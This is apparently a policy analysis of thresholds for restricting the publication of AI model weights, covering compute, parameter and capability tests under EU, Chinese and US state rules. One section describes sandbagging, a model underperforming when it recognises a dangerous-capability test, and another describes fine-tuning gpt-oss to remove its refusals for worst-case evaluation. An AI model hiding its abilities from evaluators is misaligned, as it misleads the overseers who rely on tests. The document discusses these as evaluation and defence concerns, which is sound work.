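Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. If training a model with that ability takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026, it will take a quarter of that in 2028, and a law that still sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP will not cover the newer model.

Developers can also get under a threshold without waiting for better algorithms. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much compute four techniques can save or hide.

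The first is fine-tuning. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tune it with another 1.8 × 10^25. The total is over 10^26, but a law that counts only the original training run would not cover the model. Pistillo and Villalobos found a measurable performance gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute. They would count fine-tuning above 15% of that compute.

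Distillation and other ways of reusing an existing model can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. A student model trained with 10^25 FLOP might therefore be as capable as one trained from scratch with 10^26. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them and adopted California's wording.

A developer can also train a small model, add parameters to it and continue training, which saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the training compute. A model that would have needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch might then need between 4.8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26, so the technique only sometimes gets it under the threshold.

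The last technique moves computing from training to use. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and much of their cost comes from those answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can usually make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. They want regulators to take this into account, but that is hard with open weights. The people who download the model decide how long it runs on each question, so a well-funded attacker can get more out of the same model than a hobbyist can.

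Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that all of these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. The estimates are good enough to show that drafters need to specify whose compute counts and from which stages, but drafters shouldn't copy the percentages into a statute without fresh measurements.

California's legislature tried to deal with some of this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The performance test would have covered a newcomer that reached that level with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a spending test, so that a model had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The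 final version also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million.

Requiring both compute and spending makes a rule narrower over time, because computing gets cheaper. If a 10^26 training run costs $150 million today and the price of computing halves, the same run costs $75 million and is no longer covered, although the model is just as capable. Spending is also easier to dispute than compute. SB 1047 left developers to assess the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training, and a developer near the limit would have had good reason to leave out failed runs and early experiments.

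### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the two most common thresholds. As of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26.

They first projected the world's total computing for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold each year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In that period, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much of the total.

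| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also rises every year. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Neither forecast gives the number of models that a particular law would bind. Kumar and Manning's figures include models that developers might never offer in the country concerned, and leave out modified versions that a law might cover. Their data include only well-known models, so the medians are probably too low.

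One proposed alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it includes every model whose training run was at least a tenth as large, the median forecast is that it will cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

A calculation shows why that number stays steady. Suppose the largest run takes a fifth of the year's training compute, and models within a factor of ten of it together take 90% and average 30% of its size. The number of such models is 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.3), or 15. Total compute doesn't appear in the calculation, so the answer is the same if everyone trains with a hundred times as much. With a fixed threshold, the number of models covered depends heavily on the total. If the largest runs grow 4.5 times a year, a model one-tenth the size of the largest will reach today's record in about a year and a half.

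A moving threshold keeps an agency's workload manageable, but it can exempt a dangerous model that no one has made safer. If a model at the bottom of the covered range can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after another company's larger training run pushes it out of that range. A moving threshold makes sense for deciding which models a limited staff should test, but a restriction on publishing would need another criterion to keep dangerous models covered.

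### The EU's 10^25 presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, unless its developer shows otherwise. According to Maldonado, the developer does this by demonstrating that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as parameter count, benchmark results and number of users, and it can change the threshold.

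The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, collect information on serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties don't forbid publishing the weights, but the Act's exemption for open models doesn't cover models with systemic risk, however open the licence is. Under that exemption, in Article 53, a developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, needn't prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

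An open developer whose training compute rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore takes on the documentation duties as well as the systemic-risk ones, although its model may be hardly any better. A closed developer crossing the same threshold already had the documentation duties. Open developers will also find incident reporting harder, because they can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Developers can try to rebut the presumption, which softens the effect, but a company that has just advertised its model as nearly as good as the best will have trouble arguing the opposite to a regulator.

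### China's draft export rule

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. One entry would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture. It would apply to any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

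Some press coverage, such as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, combined the size test with a requirement that the developer had used "important data". In China, this term means roughly data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the draft, lists the data test as a separate entry, so a model can need a licence because of its size even if its developer used no important data.

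The compute test covered no released Chinese model on 20 October. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. At recent growth rates they would reach it in about a year, though Chinese developers may take longer because they have fewer advanced chips. A developer could stay below the threshold by using any of the techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. Officials would also struggle to detect false figures, because published weights don't record how much compute was used to train them.

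Anyone can count the parameters in a released weights file. ChinaTalk identified four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Others will probably follow, since several developers already have models near or above one trillion and Alibaba has announced plans for models of five to ten trillion.

China's regulators have a good reason to use parameters as well as compute, because a compute test alone would make some large models look small. Developers short of chips often build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time, can therefore be trained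 on 35 trillion tokens with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If all its parameters were active, the same training would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The number of parameters is still a design choice, and a developer can stay below a two-trillion threshold by stopping at 1.99 trillion. Some of the most capable models also fall below it. In October, no model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had two trillion parameters, yet the company had published GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that turned Firefox fixes into working exploits. The draft covers some hacking ability in separate entries, but a country that copied only the parameter threshold would have allowed the release of GLM-5.3 and restricted larger models that were worse at hacking.

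The ranking test is the vaguest. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, covering overall performance, specialised abilities, global usage, safety, training efficiency and other measures. It names no organisation, and different rankings often disagree. If a single organisation published top-ten lists for five measures, there would be up to 50 qualifying places, although American models will hold many of them. A mediocre model could qualify because it is widely used, and a developer could need a licence because its model ranked among the ten safest.

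A model's rank is also assessed at the time of export, so a developer whose model is ninth this month can wait until rivals' releases push it to eleventh. The developer could also keep the model off public leaderboards before release, or fill the places above it with other versions offered only as a service.

### What China's draft leaves alone

The draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Restricted technology that a developer is about to release as open source may qualify for automatic authorisation, which the commerce ministry says will amount to approval on filing. Akin notes that the ministries haven't published all the details. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or online service without an export licence, because the developer keeps the weights.

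As a result, a Chinese developer needs an ordinary licence to share its weights with one foreign bank, but may get a licence automatically if it publishes the same weights for everyone, including that bank. Once published, the weights fall outside the rule. China's draft is therefore aimed more at commercial transfers than at open release, even though its tests would suit a release restriction. ChinaTalk also points out that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the final rule is issued.

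The rule is still a draft, but its registration requirement took effect on 16 October. Until the final list comes into force, exporters must register any transfer, foreign licence or change of control involving the listed technologies, and must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licences, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). ChinaTalk's count from two days earlier shows no DeepSeek model above two trillion parameters, so DeepSeek may have registered because of the ranking test or another entry, or to be safe.

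The public consultation closed on 15 November. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, then defended the draft as routine. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December.

Chinese developers were already becoming more cautious. Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of models they released, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They link these decisions to the draft, which would ban exports of some AI attack tools altogether, but the companies may also have been responding to earlier warnings from Beijing. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to withhold the weights, because people who can't download a model have to pay to use it.

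### One model under both sets of rules

A hypothetical Chinese developer has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The developer wants to publish the weights and offer the model in Europe.

| Test | The model's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU: more than 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | Over, so presumed to pose systemic risk |
| China: at least 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | Under, by a factor of five |
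| China: at least 2 trillion parameters | 2.4 trillion | Over |
| China: global top ten | Depends on the ranking and the date | Uncertain until export |

In Europe the developer may publish the model, but it loses the open-source exemption and takes on the duties for systemic risk unless it can rebut the presumption. Under the Chinese draft, meeting the parameter test alone means the developer needs a licence, which it may receive automatically if it is releasing the model as open source. California's law wouldn't treat the model as a frontier model, because it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

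Now suppose the developer redesigns the model to have 1.9 trillion parameters but keeps the same compute and capability. The model no longer meets China's parameter test, so only the ranking test might still cover it there, while its treatment in the EU doesn't change. If the developer instead distils the same capability into a 2.4-trillion-parameter model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and only that final run counts, the new model escapes the EU's presumption but still meets China's parameter test, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

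### Which firms gain from each threshold

Any of these thresholds helps closed developers when it is used in a rule about publishing weights. OpenAI or Anthropic could train a model far above the threshold and sell access to it the next day, while an open developer with a smaller model waited for permission to release it. The choice of measure mostly determines which open developers need permission.

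A fixed compute threshold favours developers that can build capable models with little compute or distil somebody else's model. By ChinaTalk's figures, an American rule set at 10^26 operations would restrict an American company that published a model of that size but none of its Chinese rivals, even if the rule extended to Chinese companies. As training runs grow, the threshold will also reach smaller companies' ordinary models. Start-ups will then have to pay for lawyers and testing teams that established firms already have.

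A threshold tied to the largest training run favours companies whose own runs are less than a tenth of that size. It also gives the leader some control over everyone else's obligations, because one very large run raises the threshold for the whole industry. If that run is secret, the leader may be the only company that knows where the threshold should be.

Spending tests favour late entrants, who can buy the same compute more cheaply than the pioneers did. That makes them attractive to a drafter worried about entrenching incumbents, but the models that drop out of the rule are no less dangerous than before. (California's current law keeps its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which measures the company's size instead of the model's.)

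Parameter tests favour companies with plenty of chips, which can train a smaller model for longer to reach a given level of ability. Developers short of chips turn to very large mixture-of-experts models, so a two-trillion-parameter threshold would restrict them more. In China in October, that threshold would also have favoured DeepSeek and Zhipu over Moonshot and Alibaba. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's statement to reporters that it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft. This doesn't show that any company influenced the threshold, but lowering it to one trillion would have changed which of them needed licences.

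Of these thresholds, a ranking test helps incumbents most, because it restricts an open developer as soon as its model is good enough to compete with theirs. If the restriction covers the top ten models, for example, a developer ranked twentieth can publish freely until it reaches tenth, when customers might start leaving the paid services for its model. Closed developers ranked above it lose nothing, and they would have good reason to lobby over which leaderboards count.

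## Thresholds based on dangerous capability

A capability threshold covers a model based on what people can do with it, regardless of how much computing power its developer used. GLM-5.3 had too few parameters to meet the size test in China's draft, but a threshold based on the ability to build exploits would have covered it. However, measuring a capability takes longer than counting parameters and leaves more room for argument.

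### Choosing a harm, an attacker and a task

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) use eight categories of risk, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They think a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse sidelines harms that AI already causes. A ban on publishing weights needs a shorter list, though their broader one may be right for AI policy as a whole. Discrimination depends mainly on how a bank or employer uses a model, so testing the weights cannot show in advance whether it will occur. Their definition of intolerable risk also includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", which an official could use to block the release of almost any popular model.

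If the drafter picks one harm, such as ransomware gangs shutting down hospitals, the next step is to describe the gang. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, finds that developers often skip this step or do it vaguely. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The gang might have $200,000, six months, and competent programmers but no exploit specialists. A state agency with ten times the budget could get much more out of the same model, so a test result means little unless it is clear which attacker the test represents.

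Zhang would have testers write down the profile of the assumed attacker before they test, as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. This matters even more in a legal rule, because officials, or the companies advising them, could otherwise choose the profile after seeing which models would fail.

The drafter then needs a task close to the harm, such as breaking into a simulated hospital network from outside and taking control of it within 48 hours, with no expert help. Explaining how ransomware works is too easy, since anyone can find an explanation with a search engine. Testers can automate the network task. For biology, they may need human uplift trials, in which some novices work with the model, others work without it, and testers compare the results.

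Raman and colleagues call even a good task an imperfect proxy for risk. Some researchers would rather set thresholds directly by the likelihood and severity of harm. Raman and colleagues reply that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to give a broad range instead of a clear cutoff. A developer can't tell from such a range whether it may publish its model.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

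Testing a model as released mostly measures its willingness to answer dangerous questions. When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored above the human expert baseline after OpenAI's researchers trained it not to refuse and improved its biology skills. A threshold based on the first score would have missed the capability an attacker could get by retraining the weights.

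The rule should therefore require testers to remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, and give it the tools an attacker would use, such as a web browser or a command line. It should also set a limit on their spending. If the attacker profile describes a gang with $200,000, a tester who spends $5 million on fine-tuning is measuring what a much better-funded attacker could do.

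### Setting a pass mark

Attackers can try again, so a threshold that sounds low may still be dangerous. Suppose officials restrict models that succeed in at least a fifth of attempts. A model that breaks into one hospital in ten would fall below that threshold, but it would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

A model then succeeds in 15 of 100 test runs. That looks like a pass, but chance alone could account for several of those runs. The usual 95% interval is

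p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the measured success rate and n the number of runs. Here it runs from about 8% to 22%, so the true rate might be above the line.

The law must specify who bears that doubt. If the developer has to show that the whole interval lies below 20%, it can publish only if its model succeeds in 13 runs or fewer. If the agency has to show that the whole interval lies above 20%, it can hold the model back only after 29 successes or more. A model with 14 to 28 successes can therefore be published under the second rule but not under the first. With 400 runs, the disputed range shrinks to roughly 16.5% to 24%, but someone has to pay for four times as much testing.

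Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which would put the burden on the developer. That makes sense when the risk is a pandemic, but for ordinary cybercrime it would hold back many harmless models, which would suit closed competitors.

The last element is a comparison with models people can already download, because a hold does little good when an equal model is freely available. The finished clause might read:

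> A developer may not publish a model's weights if, after the fine-tuning in Annex A, the model succeeds in at least one-fifth of the attacks in Annex B, unless a model that the public can already download does as well after the same fine-tuning.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked much the same two questions about gpt-oss: whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to a "High" level of danger, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. For biology, High means the model could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could already get, in creating known biological threats.

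Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train an equally capable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell close to 0%, and it kept its general ability.

They also trained the model to look up biology on the web. Its training material included public biology datasets, questions written with specialists, and laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles of high-school and college difficulty and held back professional-level puzzles for the final test. They also ran models on five simulated networks.

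The main comparison was with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. The biology results follow.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Debugging protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
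| Long written answers (Gryphon Free Response) | Worse | No clear difference from Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 or Qwen 3 Thinking |
| Troubleshooting (TroubleshootingBench) | Worse | Better by more than chance would explain |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the DeepSeek model with web browsing. The fine-tuned model fell short of o3 in hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

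This was a much harder test than counting refusals, and it shows that a developer can run such a test before release. But Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what the other open models could do at worst. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The bias did little harm here, because OpenAI was deciding about its own product and released it anyway. In a legal test, the same bias would block newcomers' models that add nothing to what attackers already have.

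The set of models to compare also changed during the work. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking because both came out after it finished its analysis. A regulator that takes three months over a comparison will often have to redo part of it.

### The comparison clause in the AI Diffusion Rule

American law has already included a comparison with open models, in a rule that applied to closed ones. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which it rescinded that May. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. It set a presumption of denial for most countries and easier terms for 18 allies and partners. BIS exempted published weights because no known open-weight model had used that much computing, the best ones were weaker than the best closed models,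 and their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* added that BIS couldn't have controlled the distribution of published weights anyway.

BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one from licensing. Anyone planning an attack could download the better model, so stealing the weaker one would be pointless. Another stated aim was "to reduce the economic impact on developers of closed models". As open models improved, these developers would need fewer licences.

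To apply the exemption, officials had to identify the most capable published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. They then estimated how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train an equally capable model. A closed model trained with fewer operations needed no licence. If the estimate was 4 × 10^26, the threshold was in effect four times its original level.

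BIS added that, to give developers certainty, the estimate should not fall as algorithms improved. The threshold could therefore rise but not fall. An exporter could classify its own model using official guidance or ask BIS to do it. National Law Review warned that classifying one's own closed model against a published one might be very difficult.

The conversion into operations also favoured the leading firms, perhaps by accident. BIS observed that closed developers had private methods that produced more capable models with the same amount of computing. Suppose published methods would need 4 × 10^26 operations to match the best open model, while a closed developer needs only 2 × 10^26. If that developer uses 3 × 10^26, its model will be better than the open one and still exempt. Drafters who want to compare abilities should compare test results directly.

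Neither comparison was available for the most prominent American restriction of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to Khawam, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. In 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had not restricted access through apps and online services. Officials can issue a directive about two named models quickly, but unless they publish the test behind it, other developers can't tell what would lead to the same restriction on their models.

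### What a comparison clause does to competition

Applied to open release, the clause lets a developer publish any model no more dangerous than what people can already download. This limits how much the rule can protect an incumbent. A closed developer may benefit while its open rivals' releases are on hold, but only until any laboratory publishes an equally dangerous model. Amazon's Ergo, which trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro when Ergo's weights came out, could have been released without delay under the clause if it was no better than Kimi at the dangerous task.

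A domestic open developer that gets ahead of foreign ones on a restricted ability has to wait for a competitor abroad to catch up before releasing its model, and by then the competitor has won the users. American open developers could match the world's best open models but could not surpass them on any restricted ability, which would benefit American closed developers and Chinese open ones. This drawback is a good reason to keep the list of restricted abilities short.

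One careless release can also lift the restriction for everyone. Suppose the best downloadable model succeeds in 10% of test attacks, and five American companies each have an unreleased model that succeeds in about 30%. A foreign laboratory then publishes one that succeeds in 32%, without warning hospitals. All five companies would then be free to publish the next day. Holding their models back would prevent little further harm, because most of the damage would already be done. It might still help if the foreign model needs a rack of expensive chips and one of the five runs on a laptop.

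The drafter can limit the effect and still keep the comparison with a reference model. Officials should compare each dangerous ability separately, since the release of a model that excels at hacking doesn't show that it is safe to publish one that excels at virology. An aggregate of benchmarks, like the one BIS chose, loses that distinction. Officials should also confirm that the public can download the reference model and run it on similar hardware. Lifting the threshold should end the hold but leave duties to test and report in place. A developer shouldn't be able to rely on a release that it or an affiliate made in breach of the rule.

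Measurement error is a bigger problem when a new model is compared with a reference model than when it is compared with a pass mark, because both models' scores are uncertain. If the new model succeeds in 15 of 100 runs and the reference model in 11 of 100, the difference is four points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +13. With an interval that wide, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually fail, whether that is the developer trying to show that its model is no more dangerous or the agency trying to show that it is. A fixed tolerance of, say, five points is easier to apply. Officials should measure it from a baseline set on a fixed date, so that small increases can't accumulate.

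### How leading firms can shape the test

Leading firms know the most about dangerous capabilities because their models usually develop them first, so these firms tend to write the tests. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench and first reported results on it in its gpt-oss work, where its own model outscored the other open-weight models. Nothing suggests that OpenAI biased the test, and the result made its release look riskier. But if an agency based a legal threshold on a company's test, that company would have had months to study it before its rivals saw it.

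Incumbents hold the reference results that other models would be compared against. OpenAI could use o3 without its refusals as a baseline because it owned the model. A start-up could test only the ordinary version, which might refuse the questions the comparison depends on. If a law defined danger as "more capable than o3", rivals would depend on OpenAI to tell them what the threshold was.

The definition of danger is the part of a threshold that is hardest to protect from capture. A closed developer could build a model with a new level of hacking ability, sell access to it, and warn officials that this level is too dangerous for open release when its open rivals are only months from reaching it. The warning may be sincere and correct, but it would be worth a great deal of money to the company even if the company didn't believe it.

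Officials can look at what a company did before its rivals came close to judge whether it believes a capability is dangerous. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, when no open-weight model could match it. That is better evidence than a warning issued the week before a competitor's launch. A rule can also impose duties on developers of closed models with the same level of ability, such as protecting the weights from theft and restricting who may use them. A firm would then think harder before asking for a low threshold.

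Open developers and chip makers have the opposite incentive. They can weaken the rule without repealing it by pushing for a pass mark that no model will reach for years, or for a test that leaves out fine-tuning. A regulator can resist both kinds of pressure by publicly fixing the attacker, the task and the pass mark before it knows which companies' models are close to passing, and by having people who work for none of those companies run the tests.

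### Hidden abilities and worn-out tests

A developer could also train a model to do badly when it recognises the test. This is usually called sandbagging, and a model might do it without the developer intending it. Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task is a partial defence, because an ability that training has only suppressed should return quickly.

Testers can also look for dangerous-capability results that don't match a model's general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved some biology-related material in gpt-oss's original training data, and Wallace and colleagues checked whether this had weakened the model's biology. They compared it with OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction. The two models scored similarly on biology. An agency could use this kind of comparison to spot suspicious gaps. If a model writes software as well as its peers but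 fails at exploits that they manage easily, testers should find out why before clearing it for release.

Benchmarks also become less useful once many models score near the top, because the scores no longer show which model is more dangerous. Zhang reports that on OpenAI's questions about tacit biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the best open and closed models came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts. The agency needs authority to replace a test like that quickly, and it needs older models' scores on the new one. Otherwise it can't make the comparison with downloadable models.

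Harder tests don't fully solve the problem. In February 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, even after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that it would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

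Drafters have to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive. A workable rule would let an inconclusive result extend a hold only for the gravest harms, and only when no downloadable model has already reached the same level. In all other cases the agency would need positive evidence of danger. Extending the hold after every inconclusive result would eventually block every strong open model, because no developer can prove that a dangerous capability is absent. But if inconclusive results always led to release, the threshold would stop working just as models become dangerous.

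### Using compute to choose models and capability to decide

Compute thresholds are cheaper to apply and more predictable than capability thresholds, though they hold back harmless models and miss dangerous ones that were cheap to train. Under a capability threshold, a company may spend $100 million training a model and learn only afterwards that it can't release the weights. Testing the model partway through training reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

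The usual compromise uses both compute and capability thresholds. Raman and colleagues describe compute as the common first measure for identifying models that need further evaluation. A developer that plans to exceed the compute threshold tells the agency, and testers then examine the model for the listed abilities, but exceeding the threshold never blocks publication by itself.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose developers want to publish 100 models in a year, five of them dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Each test costs $2 million, which is plausible if testers imitate an attacker as well funded as the one OpenAI assumed. In the middle column, the compute threshold selects 20 models for testing, including four of the dangerous ones. In the last column, a cheap automated screen of the other 80 selects ten more,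 including the fifth dangerous model.

| | Test all 100 | Compute picks 20 | Compute picks 20, screen adds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models held (average) | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Dangerous models published | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Harmless models held by mistake | 9.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Cost of full tests | $200 million | $40 million | $60 million |

When testers examine every model, about two-thirds of those they hold back are harmless, even though the test is right nine times in ten. This happens because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. Each of these mistakes delays a competitor that posed no danger, so testing every model can protect incumbents without anyone intending it. Selecting models by compute before testing removes most of these mistakes but lets through more models that are dangerous. The automated screen catches the additional one here because the example assumes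 it works perfectly, which no real screen would.

A second route into testing is still necessary. According to ChinaTalk's figures, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 would have gone to testing under a first-stage threshold of 10^26 training operations. That includes GLM-5.3, even if its developer had asked to publish it in the United States. A model should therefore also be tested if it beats the best downloadable models on a public hacking or biology benchmark, whatever its training compute.

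The compute count should also include work done by other models. Under a useful provision of the AI Diffusion Rule, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. This provision would make it harder for a developer that distilled a closed model to stay under the first-stage threshold.

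A low first-stage threshold does less harm in this design than in a rule that restricts release based on compute alone, because a harmless model that crosses the threshold can still be published after testing. Developers would still have to pay for the test, and a flat bill of $2 million would burden a start-up far more than it would OpenAI.

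## Exempting small developers without exempting dangerous models

Complying with a release restriction costs a developer roughly the same whether it has 20 customers or 20 million. Suppose a full test of one model costs $2 million, and lawyers and staff time add another $1 million. A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 15% of that on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.015%. If the start-up expected to earn less than $3 million from the release, it would probably not release the model, and its larger rivals would have one less competitor even if they had never lobbied for the restriction.

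Legislators usually respond by exempting small firms. That works well enough when a small firm can do only a little harm, but a model's danger doesn't depend on how many people its developer employs. A ransomware gang can do as much damage with weights from a 30-person company as with the same weights from OpenAI.

If the rule has a comparison clause, exempting small developers could also undo the rule for large ones. Suppose six companies hold equally dangerous models and only the smallest company is exempt. Once that company publishes its model, the clause lets the other five publish theirs. A large company that wanted to publish would therefore have a reason to help the small one publish first.

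### Who counts as small in state law

Laws in California, New York and Illinois include cut-offs meant to spare small developers. These laws require safety documents and incident reports and don't stop anyone from publishing weights, but the drafter of a release restriction would be tempted to borrow their definitions.

SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, covered models based on their compute and cost, regardless of the developer's size. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

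Its successor, SB 53, sorts companies by revenue. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act of 2025 originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that threshold with California's revenue threshold, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois adopted the same revenue threshold in July and added a yearly outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

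| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has the strictest duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Replaced in March 2026 | Developers of frontier models with over $100 million in total training compute |
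| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Same as SB 53 |

Spending and revenue cut-offs spare different companies. An investor-funded start-up might spend $1.2 billion a year on AI research, including $300 million on training frontier models, and have $40 million in revenue. New York's original spending test would have covered it, but the revenue test exempts it as small. A retailer with $30 billion in sales would count as large under the revenue test as soon as it started training its first frontier model, even if it had one small AI team.

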